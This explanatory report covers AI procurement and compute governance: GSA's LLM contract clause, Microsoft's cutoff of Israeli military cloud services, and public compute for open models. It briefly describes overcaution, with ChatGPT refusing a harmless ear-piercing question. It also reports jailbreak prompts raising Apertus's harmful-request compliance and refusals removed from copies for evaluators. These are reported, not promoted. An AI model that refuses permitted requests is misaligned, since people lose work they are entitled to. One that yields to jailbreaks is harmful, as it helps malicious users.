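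| Cost of replacing a terminated system | Contractor liable for reasonable costs if it breaches the neutrality rules | Capped, after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

GSA's removal of the ban on refusals matters most to developers with safety systems in place. Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reported the removal, and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) said GSA had also retreated from the any-lawful-purpose licence. One law-firm commentary, Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026), still discussed a "no refusals" requirement as though it remained, but the report of its removal is more specific. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the final clause in some detail but mentions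 neither the ban nor the licence.

GSA's final clause still overrides a contractor's commercial agreements where they conflict, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), although GSA added an exception for applicable law and mandatory contract clauses. A developer can therefore keep its filters, but it can't rely on written terms that contradict the clause.

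The June text was weakest in how it separated government data from the records suppliers could keep. Suppliers could keep technical records, such as processing times, if they contained no "government usage context", a phrase GSA had not defined. Tillipman calls the traces of behaviour that users leave "data dust". Even without training on an agency's documents, a supplier might use a sudden rise in activity, or the tasks that users keep abandoning, to infer what the agency is working on and what it may buy next. Suppliers would also have classified the records themselves, with no duty to document how.

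Tillipman proposed a test with three questions. Does the information exist because the government used the system? Does it reveal how the government works? If no single record does, would many records together reveal it? GSA's final definition follows these questions closely.

She had also asked when a supplier may apply a general lesson from government work to its other products. The final clause lets suppliers keep ownership of "general capability gains" only if they do not derive from government data. A supplier that improves its design after studying where government users give up may struggle to meet that condition.

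The maker of the document tool is better off under the final clause because it no longer has to promise that the model has no foreign parts or that it will never refuse requests on policy grounds. Nvidia had argued during the consultation that duties should depend on who handles the data, and GSA now applies them to subcontractors that do. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the company can use suppliers' attestations and existing security certificates to show that it vetted them. But it remains responsible for a model it does not control, and a click-through agreement with the provider may not entitle it to the information it needs about incidents and changes.

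GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule. Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, signed the memo, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause applies to GSA solicitations issued since 19 October and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. Formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of public comment.

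### The budget office's memoranda

Several of GSA's provisions come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs agencies on spending and management. Its memorandum M-25-21 sets general policy on agencies' use of AI and requires impact assessments. The March draft required contractors to supply the information for those assessments. M-25-22 covers buying AI and, together with M-25-21, tells agencies to maximise their use of American products. GSA's March draft went further and prohibited non-American products, but in June GSA returned to a preference for American ones.

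The third memorandum, M-26-04, is about "unbiased AI". It accompanies Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. GSA's March draft required a model to be truthful, which included admitting uncertainty, and to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. GSA appeared to extend these principles from LLMs to all AI systems. Tillipman supports tests for accuracy and deliberate bias, but objects that neutrality would be judged by the same government that titled its order "Preventing Woke AI".

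GSA has since cut the list of principles and most uses of the phrase. The executive order still binds the agencies, which limits how far GSA can go. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that contractors must still hand over documents and testing methods related to "unbiased AI principles" on request. The government may also test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend its use at any time. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that term meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought the final text left officials a little room to pressure suppliers, but much less than before.

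The March draft also required contractors to make efforts to follow new OMB directives on AI when the government asked, including directives issued after the contract was signed. A developer's reviewers would therefore have had to approve the contract without knowing all the duties it could impose.

### Contracts as a substitute for law

Tillipman has repeatedly argued that contracts are a poor substitute for legislation because they lack the accountability, deliberation and permanence of a statute. The Pentagon agreements fit her description, since officials and executives negotiated them in private and outsiders have read only parts of them. A contract can also change whenever the two parties agree, and it protects outsiders only if one of the parties enforces it.

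Defenders of the government's position appeal to democratic authority, as they did in the Anthropic dispute. They argue that elected officials answer for how agencies use AI, so a supplier should not be able to forbid a use that the law allows. The commentary that still listed the "no refusals" requirement argues on more commercial grounds that an agency should get what it paid for, whatever the supplier's "commercial or political risk calculus". Filters can block harmless requests, as when ChatGPT refused to tell Tillipman whether a needle or a device was better for piercing her daughter's ears.

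The critics' best reply is that the democratic argument favours legislation by Congress. A procurement official signed GSA's clause, and no statute required it. "Any lawful purpose" also leaves much unresolved where the law does not yet adequately address what the technology can do, such as analysing purchased location data in bulk. Anthropic argued in court that a customer that dislikes a supplier's limits can buy from someone else.

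Defenders of the clause can answer that agencies have to buy AI now, whether or not Congress acts, and that if the government does not write the terms, the supplier's lawyers will. Companies can also change their policies faster than any agency can change a regulation, as Google did when it removed its ban on weapons work in a single day. Tillipman thinks the strongest defence of the March draft is that most agencies lack the expertise to negotiate good AI terms and need a strong default. She would rather build that expertise and limit the clause to matters such as data limits, testing and the right to change suppliers.

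The complaint about secrecy is much weaker against GSA's clause than against the Pentagon's agreements. GSA published two drafts, held a public hearing, received more than 75 comments over the summer and changed the text substantially in response. The complaint about lack of permanence is stronger, because GSA proposed and dropped the refusal ban within about four months without a vote in Congress, and could propose it again. Even supporters of GSA's final text disagree about the procedure. Tillipman did not object to a class deviation because the government had gone too long without protections, while McSherry thought GSA should have completed the formal process first.

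Suppliers also had more power here than Anthropic had in its dispute with the Pentagon, because so many of them objected to the same text. Some of the administration's natural allies also objected. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argued that the March draft would undermine President Trump's own goals for AI. After this criticism, GSA dropped the refusal ban in June, whereas the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by designating the company a supply chain risk. In July, Menaka Kalaskar, who heads Palantir's US government legal team, warned that agencies would have to buy the most advanced models outside GSA if the major developers rejected the revised terms, according to FedScoop's *Despite revisions, GSA’s proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say*. GSA relaxed several of those terms in September.

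## Microsoft: withdrawing services after a contract was signed

The disputes over the Pentagon's and GSA's terms were mostly about what a supplier must agree to. Microsoft's problem was that a longtime customer, Israel's Ministry of Defense, appeared to be breaking terms already in force. In September 2025 Microsoft turned off some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Journalists had reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was keeping intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. In May, Microsoft had announced that its own review had found no breach.

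### The Sensitive Uses review

Microsoft's main internal check on high-risk AI is its Sensitive Uses review, which dates from 2019. Staff must report an AI system for review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) gives computer vision in public spaces as an example of a system that could restrict human rights, because it could discourage people from assembling.

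The Office of Responsible AI runs the programme. Its reviewers include engineers, lawyers, social scientists and international relations experts, and they can call on a panel of colleagues who specialise in human rights, privacy and security. The reviewers set requirements that often go beyond Microsoft's general rules for AI.

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an undated training page that may describe an older structure, describes how the company escalates difficult cases. An employee submits the case, and a local "Responsible AI Champ" gathers the facts and looks for precedents. If there are none, the case goes to a working group of experts and then to a company-wide committee on AI ethics. The senior leadership team decides novel, high-impact cases. Today a Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents oversees the wider programme. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president,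 and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council, which includes heads of sales as well as engineering. Microsoft, like Google, therefore includes people with an interest in the deals in its oversight.

The training page also describes a case in which the working group approved only part of a request. A law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around the prison. The working group refused to support the first use because the technology was not reliable enough for uncontrolled settings. It allowed a trial of the other two, on condition that people kept control of the system, the agency trained its staff, and the agency came back to Microsoft before extending the system to anything else. The last condition allows for review after acceptance, but it depends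 on the customer reporting its own change of plan.

The programme had handled more than 1,900 submissions by June 2026, over 450 of them in the preceding twelve months, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Nearly 30% of the recent cases were systems built for particular customers. Of those, almost 21% came from healthcare and 10% from financial services, but Microsoft gives no share for defence or intelligence. These figures count submissions, so they do not show how often reviewers stopped a deal.

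Cloud storage alone appears to fall outside the review, because Microsoft says the programme covers "all types of AI systems, generative or otherwise", and storage is not an AI system. It is less clear whether the review applies when a customer stores recordings and then runs Microsoft's standard transcription or translation tools on them. This use could easily restrict human rights, but Microsoft's reviewers look mainly at what the company itself builds or deploys, and here the customer would combine the services.

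Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* mentions the company's separate pre-contract review for national security work only as something it is now improving. The summary does not explain how that review worked or whether the Israeli contracts went through it.

### The first review

By early 2025 Microsoft was under pressure from staff and the public over press reports about the Israeli military's use of its products in the Gaza war. It carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. On 15 May Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms of service or its AI code of conduct.

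The statement said Microsoft cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and had no view of the government cloud that other companies, including Google and Amazon under Project Nimbus, supply to Israel. It said the review behind that finding did not cover either.

Microsoft also disclosed that it had given the Israeli government emergency support beyond its commercial agreements in the weeks after the 7 October 2023 attacks, to help rescue hostages. It approved some requests and refused others, which suggests that someone at the company was judging individual uses at the time. Microsoft has not identified who that was or described the requests it refused.

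Microsoft said in its May statement that armies typically use their own software, or products from defence contractors, for the kind of surveillance its employees were asking about, a claim that soon looked doubtful. It may be true of the software that analyses the calls, but an army can still rent the storage that software relies on from a general cloud company.

### The August reporting and the second review

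On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published an investigation into Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence service (Capacity, *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit*, 2025). The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* summarises the findings. Since 2022 the unit had reportedly stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in a "customised and segregated area" of Azure, and its system could capture millions of calls a day. Leaked Microsoft documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes and identify targets. Microsoft said its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had not known what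 kind of data the unit planned to store.

Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy. Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. The reviewers therefore had a narrower question to answer than in the first review, and the contract was already clear on it.

Smith told employees on 25 September that Microsoft had disabled services to a unit within the ministry. His memo, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, said the review had found evidence that "supports elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. AP News' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out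 mass surveillance. The memo had to be more guarded because nobody at Microsoft or Covington had looked at the recordings.

Microsoft therefore acted without direct proof of what the files contained. It discussed the suspension with the ministry and gave officials a chance to show that their use of the disabled services complied with the terms. A supplier can offer this chance even if it cannot inspect the customer's data, because the customer can explain what the data is.

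Covington later finished its work, and its factual findings did not change. Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026 (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). The company's public summary adds no figures on how much data the ministry stored or for how long.

### What Microsoft could see

Microsoft ran the servers but had promised customers not to read what they kept there. Smith wrote that the company does not access customer content "in this type of investigation". The review instead used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. From records like these, a reviewer can tell how much storage a customer uses, in which country, and which AI services it pays for, but not whether a recording is of a suspect under investigation or of a whole town.

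The promise makes sense because hospitals, banks and other governments use the same cloud, and few would stay if the provider opened their files whenever someone made an accusation. Smith pointed to the business value of customers' trust.

He also cited privacy to explain why the journalists had known more than Microsoft. Some of the Guardian's sources were outside the company and, he said, "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". People who worked with the recordings could describe their content, which Microsoft could not confirm by itself because of those commitments.

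It does not fully explain why the first review found nothing. The Guardian also relied on leaked Microsoft documents, and the second review found its evidence in company records without opening customer files. Microsoft therefore already had some of the warning signs in May. The first reviewers may have missed them because they were looking mainly for evidence that the technology had harmed people in Gaza, whereas Covington knew which unit, country and services to examine from the August allegations, which Microsoft called "additional and precise".

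The Israeli office may also not have told headquarters what it knew. In May 2026 the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that global management had been investigating whether the subsidiary was open about the ministry's use of Microsoft systems. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, was leaving after four years, several managers responsible for government business had also gone, and Microsoft France had taken over the office. According to Ya Libnan's *Microsoft fires head of its Israeli subsidiary over surveillance of Palestinians* (2026), Globes linked the investigation to the company's legal exposure in Europe, where the servers were. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* reports that Microsoft would not comment on the investigation and referred Globes to its earlier announcement that Haimovich was leaving. The company has not publicly said that it dismissed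 him for misconduct.

The Guardian reported that the inquiry also examined whether Israeli employees felt torn between Microsoft and the military, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Microsoft's follow-up steps include a review of how it manages security clearances in certain countries outside the United States. Secrecy rules could keep employees with clearances from reporting a problem to headquarters. The same could be true of OpenAI's engineers at the Pentagon.

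Microsoft could switch off its service but had chosen not to inspect the customer's content. Anthropic, by contrast, could neither read the Pentagon's prompts nor shut Claude down. Classifiers like OpenAI's might detect more misuse, but they require the customer to let the supplier's software inspect classified work.

### What stopped and what continued

Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It did not name the unit, though press reports identified it as Unit 8200. It has not publicly listed the services or said what they were worth.

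Microsoft kept most of its relationship with the ministry. In a June 2026 summary, the company said it still provides the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI services, including translation. Smith had told staff that work to protect Israel's cybersecurity would not be affected. Continuing to provide translation is awkward because the Guardian's sources said the military had used Azure to translate intercepted calls. The ministry is large and has many ordinary uses for a translation tool, but Microsoft would find it just as hard to see what another unit was translating.

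In 2024 the ministry also signed a contract, running until 2027, for software licences worth about 464 million shekels ($125 million). Middle East Eye found the contract in an Israeli finance ministry report, according to Madhyamam's *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide*. The records do not identify the software or the units that use it. Experts thought the contract might renew a three-year deal from 2021 worth $133 million. Globes expected the ministry to try to renew other important contracts in 2026, probably on a smaller scale.

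A company can therefore withdraw some services after signing a contract, and fairly quickly. Microsoft suspended services 50 days after the Guardian's article, without ending its business with the ministry. This was easier because Microsoft controlled the servers and its standard terms contained a prohibition that applied to every customer. Under an any-lawful-use term, Microsoft would have had no such prohibition to rely on.

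The withdrawal achieved less for the people whose calls were recorded. The Guardian reported that the system had been running for about three years, and Microsoft could not reverse any strike planned with the help of the recordings. The data appeared to have left the Netherlands soon after the article came out, and sources said Unit 8200 intended to move it to Amazon's cloud, so the surveillance could continue with another supplier. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026) urged Google and Amazon to take notice.

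### Staff criticism and the new controls

Employees had objected well before the Guardian's investigation. The campaign group No Azure for Apartheid repeatedly protested against the company, according to Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls* (2026), and activists disrupted its 2025 developer conference in Seattle. Ya Libnan reports that Microsoft dismissed some of the protesting employees, and that developers at the game studio Arkane Lyon called on Microsoft to divest from Israel. The campaigners wanted Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military, so suspending certain services for one unit was unlikely to satisfy them.

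Smith replied in September that Microsoft is "not a government or a country" but a company that decides what to sell. He said it had opposed mass surveillance of civilians everywhere for more than two decades. The May statement names employees' concerns, alongside the public's, as a reason for the first review, but staff pressure alone did not produce the evidence that changed the company's decision.

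In autumn 2025 Microsoft introduced "Trusted Technology Review", a channel for employees to report concerns about how the company develops or deploys technology. Reports can be anonymous, and the company says its rules against retaliation apply. If an engineer in Israel had noticed the segregated storage area in 2022, a report through this kind of channel might have alerted headquarters three years sooner. Whether employees use it will depend partly on how they interpret their colleagues' dismissals.

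The other measures came from Covington's suggestions and Microsoft's own ideas. The company is strengthening its pre-contract review for national security customers and giving staff clearer guidance on acceptable use. It will also re-examine its policies periodically as a project grows or a conflict begins. That would address a weakness in approving a deal only once, since the war in Gaza began more than a year after Unit 8200 reportedly started using Azure. None of the announced measures gives Microsoft a new way to check what a government stores in its account, so the company will still depend on employees, journalists or the customer's own people to report misuse.

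A shareholder proposal published in July by the advocacy group IPJC (2026) calls Microsoft's human rights checks ineffective and says they expose the company to legal, operational and reputational risks. It cites the staff opposition, a boycott and divestment campaign, and a European data protection matter as evidence that some of these risks have already materialised. It also raises the use of Microsoft's technology in US immigration enforcement, where the customer is Microsoft's home government.

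## Public supercomputers and grants for open models

Microsoft could switch off the Israeli ministry's services because it owned the servers. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, often train on state-owned machines, which gives the state leverage over the developers. The state loses most of that leverage when they publish the weights.

An international collaboration trained the model BLOOM on France's Jean Zay supercomputer, and Swiss universities trained Apertus on Alps, a national supercomputer. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, won a combined $152 million in 2025 from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the chip maker NVIDIA. Governments also subsidise computing for commercial developers, including Cohere and Sarvam.

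### BLOOM and the Jean Zay grant

The language model BLOOM, released in 2022, has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. GENCI, the French agency for national supercomputing, awarded the project time on the Jean Zay supercomputer, which the public computing centre IDRIS operates. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) write in *BLOOM* that the project began only after GENCI made the grant. Its founding members were Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and French researchers in language processing. More than 1,200 people later registered to take part.

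The founders had therefore accepted the compute before most of the people who built the model joined. The wider collaboration could decide how to use the grant but not whether to accept it. In their history of the project, Le Scao and colleagues name the funder but not the grant's size, the people who assessed the application or the criteria they used.

The best-documented duties are those the project's participants set for themselves. They wrote an ethical charter that stressed inclusivity, openness, reproducibility and responsibility, and researched the regulations that might apply outside the United States. They released BLOOM under a Responsible AI License, which lets people use and share a model but forbids certain harmful uses. A user running BLOOM on a private computer could break those terms without GENCI or Hugging Face finding out.

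The BLOOM project did consider harm. When Le Scao and colleagues introduce the model, they mainly discuss the carbon emissions of large models, the neglect of languages other than English, and the concentration of the technology in a few companies. The last two are reasons to build an open model, and none of the three concerns what someone might do with BLOOM.

### Apertus and the Alps machine

ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) lead the Apertus project, which released its first models in September 2025. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the launch of CSCS's Alps supercomputer triggered the decision to build a Swiss model, since it let researchers test whether a public machine could handle AI training on that scale. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that the part of Alps Apertus uses has 10,752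 NVIDIA GH200 chips.

The second version followed in October 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) reports a total allocation of 9 million GPU-hours for it, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. That would occupy all the GH200 chips for about five weeks. The logged production runs took roughly 2 million GPU-hours, excluding experiments, evaluation, later training stages and idle time.

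It is unclear who judged the request for those hours, or by which criteria. CSCS had an interest in the outcome, because it is one of the project's three leaders and more than a dozen of its staff contributed to the Apertus 1.5 report. Central review is meant to avoid such conflicts of interest. Apertus did not always get priority, though. For about two weeks in the middle of the project, another user needed the entire machine, and the Apertus team trained at night and at weekends when it could.

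CSCS enforced its security rules while the work was under way. The team's software visited an enormous number of websites to collect training images, and visits to the small fraction on security blacklists set off CSCS's monitoring. Repeated attempts then led internet providers to blacklist an address that Alps shares among its users, which could have disrupted unrelated science. The team paused the downloads and worked with CSCS on a filter that checked each destination against lists of known threats. In its first production run, the filter rejected fewer than 0.01% of the downloads. An operator is well placed to exercise this kind of control, which protected the machine and its other users but did not affect what the finished model could do.

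The developers tested every release candidate by hand for its usefulness in making weapons, in dual-use work and in child sexual abuse. A single likely and severe risk could block the release. They also made copies of the models with the trained refusals removed and gave outside evaluators access to them. This matters because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals. The team withholds its criteria because they could help a malicious user, but supplies its review report on request.

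The released models are fairly easy to misuse. On a standard test, the smaller one complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5% when the testers used prompts that people had written to get round its refusals. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main defence against malicious use is "capability limitations, rather than alignment", meaning that they rely on the model not being good enough to help much.

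They publish the weights and code under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, and identify every training dataset. Anyone who downloads a model from the official page must first agree to an acceptable-use policy. But Apache 2.0 lets people pass copies on, so a later user may never see the policy.

### The award to the Allen Institute

Ai2 received grant money and hardware support rather than time on an existing public machine. NSF contributed $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million to a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science. Ai2 will build open models that help scientists analyse research, write code and find connections between discoveries. Peddie reports in *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program* that the project runs for five years and that Ai2 will release the models with their weights and training data.

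The announcements do not state how much of the total is equipment. Ai2 (2025) said the support would pay for new hardware. Supermicro would supply platforms for it, and the cloud company Cirrascale would manage it. CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models* describes NVIDIA's share as "technology, resources, and expertise". If that is right, NVIDIA is providing much or all of its $77 million in kind, and the figure depends partly on how it values its own products.

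Noah Smith, a senior research director at Ai2 and a professor at the University of Washington, leads the project. The university is one of four that receive support through it. NSF made the award under its Mid-Scale Research Infrastructure programme, which funds high-impact facilities that serve a research community and are too large for an ordinary research grant but too small to count as a national laboratory. NSF also tied the award to the White House's AI Action Plan, which calls for the United States to produce the leading open models.

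Neither NSF nor Ai2 named the reviewers in its announcement or mentioned an assessment of how people might misuse the models. NSF may have asked for one in its review, though that would have been unusual, since Bateyko and Levy rarely found conditions specific to AI in US grant programmes. Both organisations stressed the duty of openness in their announcements, and Ai2 had already been publishing its data and code along with its models.

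### How Europe's AI Factories admit companies

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body in Luxembourg, buys supercomputers with member states and gives out time on them. Its AI Factories combine these machines with data, training and technical help. By July 2026 it was overseeing 19 AI Factories, according to its *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026).

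EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* lists three routes by which companies can apply. A fourth route is for science and is open to companies that take part in EU-funded research.

| Route | Intended for | Size of allocation | Who or what decides | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small companies, start-ups and beginners | Small trials | Eligibility and technical check, first come, first served | Two working days |
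| Fast Lane | Small companies and start-ups that know supercomputers | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most three months | First come, first served | Four working days |
| Large Scale | Large models and applications | More than 50,000 GPU-hours over up to a year | Panel of experts | Two cut-off dates a month |
| AI for science | Universities, public bodies and companies in EU research projects | Fixed amount for six months | Peer review | About a month |

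EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) limits the industrial routes to 30% of EuroHPC's share of time on the machines and the science route to 25%. Applicants must be in the EU or in a country associated with certain EU programmes. For the older machines, eligible countries include the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Israel and Türkiye.

A start-up that needs 40,000 GPU-hours to adapt an existing model could apply through *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* and get an answer within the week. That route's limit equals about 23 chips running continuously for three months. The main training stages of the smaller Apertus 1.5 model took about 225,000 GPU-hours, so a company planning something similar would need approval from the Large Scale panel.

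For example, reviewers for an earlier EuroHPC call gave proposals up to five points on each of three criteria, including whether the work plan was sound and feasible (EuroHPC JU, 2024). A proposal needed at least three points on each criterion and ten in total, so scoring three on all of them was not enough. The call aimed to support "ethical artificial intelligence" (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

Companies that have won one of the EU's EIC Accelerator awards for start-ups get priority and pass without further evaluation by the panel. This saves them from proving their worth twice, but the people who judged a company for the earlier award may know little about the model it now wants to train.

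The computing time is free, but EuroHPC JU says users generally have to acknowledge the machine in their publications, help with events that publicise results, and send a report when the allocation ends. Individual calls can add conditions. None of the general duties concerns the release of a model or what the model's users may do with it.

Politicians also had larger companies in mind. In 2023 President Macron shared a conference panel with the head of Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, and promised to push for European supercomputers to be open to projects training large models. Bas and Acelas (2024), in *Compute for Good*, doubted that Mistral would want time on these machines. The company already had access to Microsoft's computers, a public supercomputer must serve many users at once, and splitting a training run between sites is technically awkward.

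Smaller firms had more to gain. *EU Boosts European AI Developers with the AI Factories Call for Proposals* reports that four start-ups won an EU competition in June 2024 and shared €1 million and 8 million hours of computing. The average of 2 million hours each is forty times the current Fast Lane limit.

### Should subsidised compute come with safety conditions?

Some supporters of public funding accept that it does not make a model safe. In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) argue for models that public bodies fund and govern. They also warn that capable models could help people spread misinformation, make dangerous substances or find weaknesses in computer systems, and they say a public model needs some way to limit this.

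They see two ways to limit misuse: monitoring how people use a system and governing how developers create it. Monitoring is mostly impossible when the weights are downloadable, so the remaining chance to limit misuse is when someone allocates the compute. Bas and Acelas likewise call compute allocation a key point of intervention.

The developers of Apertus ran a demanding review, and nothing they have published suggests that CSCS required it. This may suggest that responsible teams run such reviews without being required to. But the same team wanted to release the model and had already used the compute by the time it examined the final candidates. Another recipient could do far less and still meet the duties that EuroHPC sets for all its users.

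The best reply is that these models add little to the danger. On a test of hazardous knowledge, the larger Apertus 1.5 model scored 56.7%, while Meta's Llama 3.3, which was already available to download, scored 57.1%. By this measure, blocking Apertus would have denied a malicious user almost nothing. Bas and Acelas thought in 2024 that Europe's public machines were unlikely to produce leading models, because private companies had or were planning much larger clusters and industry could use only part of the public ones. That is less reassuring now, because EuroHPC is choosing consortia to build "AI Gigafactories", from which public bodies will buy computing time, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

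It would also be impractical to review every small project for safety. EuroHPC approves these projects in two to four working days, and adding a review would ruin the scheme for the start-ups it is meant to help. Openness also has safety benefits. The Apertus team publishes checkpoints from different points in training, which let outside researchers study when an unsafe behaviour forms. Vincent and colleagues value this transparency but concede that it may conflict directly with safety for some models.

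On balance, there is a good case for attaching conditions to large allocations that will end in a public release, but not to others. A funder could require a review like the one Apertus had and ask for the results before the weights are released. The existing panel that judges Large Scale applications could read the results if it included people who understand misuse. However, GPU-hours are a crude measure of danger. A small model trained on specialised biological data might deserve more attention than a huge translation model, so funders could usefully ask what the model is for even on the short application forms.

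Money could also go to testing instead of policing. Bas and Acelas recommended giving the EU's AI Office its own reserve of computing time to evaluate the most advanced systems. Most of these systems come from private companies, which conditions on public compute would not cover.

### What a hardware donor gains

NVIDIA supplies roughly half the value of Ai2's project. It also sells the chips on which many open models run, so it benefits when researchers get used to its products. Such a donor might gain a say in how the recipient builds its models.

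No published term gives NVIDIA that say. In *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*, Wells presents the company as a partner in creating the system. The in-kind "expertise" suggests that its engineers may advise Ai2, but advising would not give NVIDIA control. The announcements don't show whether the agreement rules out interference or allows it.

Hardware can influence a project without anyone giving orders, as it did with Apertus. Having the Alps supercomputer prompted the Swiss to build a model. The team trained it with a modified version of NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software, inside containers based on NVIDIA's own. For one later stage of training, the team had to get several pieces of software working on the GH200, which has a different type of processor from most servers. Switching to another company's chips would mean redoing some of this work.

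NVIDIA seems to have had little influence on the model's design. Apertus uses an unusual activation function, the formula that transforms signals inside the network. The model was about 5% slower than comparable models during one stage of training, and Xu and colleagues attribute most of that gap to the function. An outside company that tested the smaller model also blamed the function for failures when attention layers, one part of the network, ran in NVFP4, a compact number format from NVIDIA. A team designing its model to suit NVIDIA would probably have chosen a different function.

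CSCS operates Alps as a public facility, so Apertus is not strictly a case of donor influence. Any customer that writes software for a supplier's machines becomes somewhat dependent on that supplier, but the recipient of a gift in kind also cannot choose the supplier. Ai2 can only accept or decline the $77 million in NVIDIA technology, whereas cash would let it compare NVIDIA's chips with a competitor's.

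It is hard to decline a grant or computing time when the model can't be built without it. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 open-model projects and found that participation is narrow and selective early on and broadens after release. Projects also need the most computing power early on, so whoever provides it is involved when few others are.

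Ai2's openness offers some protection. If it publishes its data and code as promised, outsiders can look for choices that make sense only on NVIDIA's hardware, and can try to run the models on other hardware. They will not be able to see which options Ai2 never considered because it already had NVIDIA's chips. Ai2 could help by publishing the terms of NVIDIA's contribution, including whether Ai2 may use NSF's $75 million to buy from a competitor.

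## Compute paid for by governments: Cohere, Sarvam and the United Arab Emirates

EuroHPC asks companies that use its supercomputers for little more than an acknowledgement and a report. Governments that pay for a single commercial developer's computing usually want more. Canada is contributing up to C$240 million towards computing for Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, and wants the computing done in Canada. India has given Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, subsidised use of thousands of processors in return for open models and probably a small shareholding. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a company that the president's brother controls is building a data centre for OpenAI, and the US government decides which chips may go into it.

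### Canada's contribution to Cohere

Chrystia Freeland, then Canada's finance minister, announced the money on 6 December 2024. Department of Finance Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere to scale-up AI compute* (2024) described it as the first investment under a new C$2 billion computing strategy. The government completed the deal in March 2025.

The money is a contribution from the Strategic Response Fund, according to *Strategic Response Fund*, a statement from Canada's industry ministry, ISED. In Canadian public finance, a contribution is a conditional payment, and the government can audit how it is spent. This one covers up to a third of a C$725 million project.

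Cohere will spend the money on computing time at a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, and train some of its models there, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre*. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, builds and operates the site. Cohere is the anchor tenant, a large customer whose early commitment helps the owner finance a building. This is why Freeland could say, in Government of Canada's *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere* (2024), that the investment would "get an AI data centre built here in Canada", although the contribution goes to a tenant. ISED also expects the project to reduce Canada's reliance on foreign infrastructure, which it does by locating the machines in Canada, although an American company will run them.

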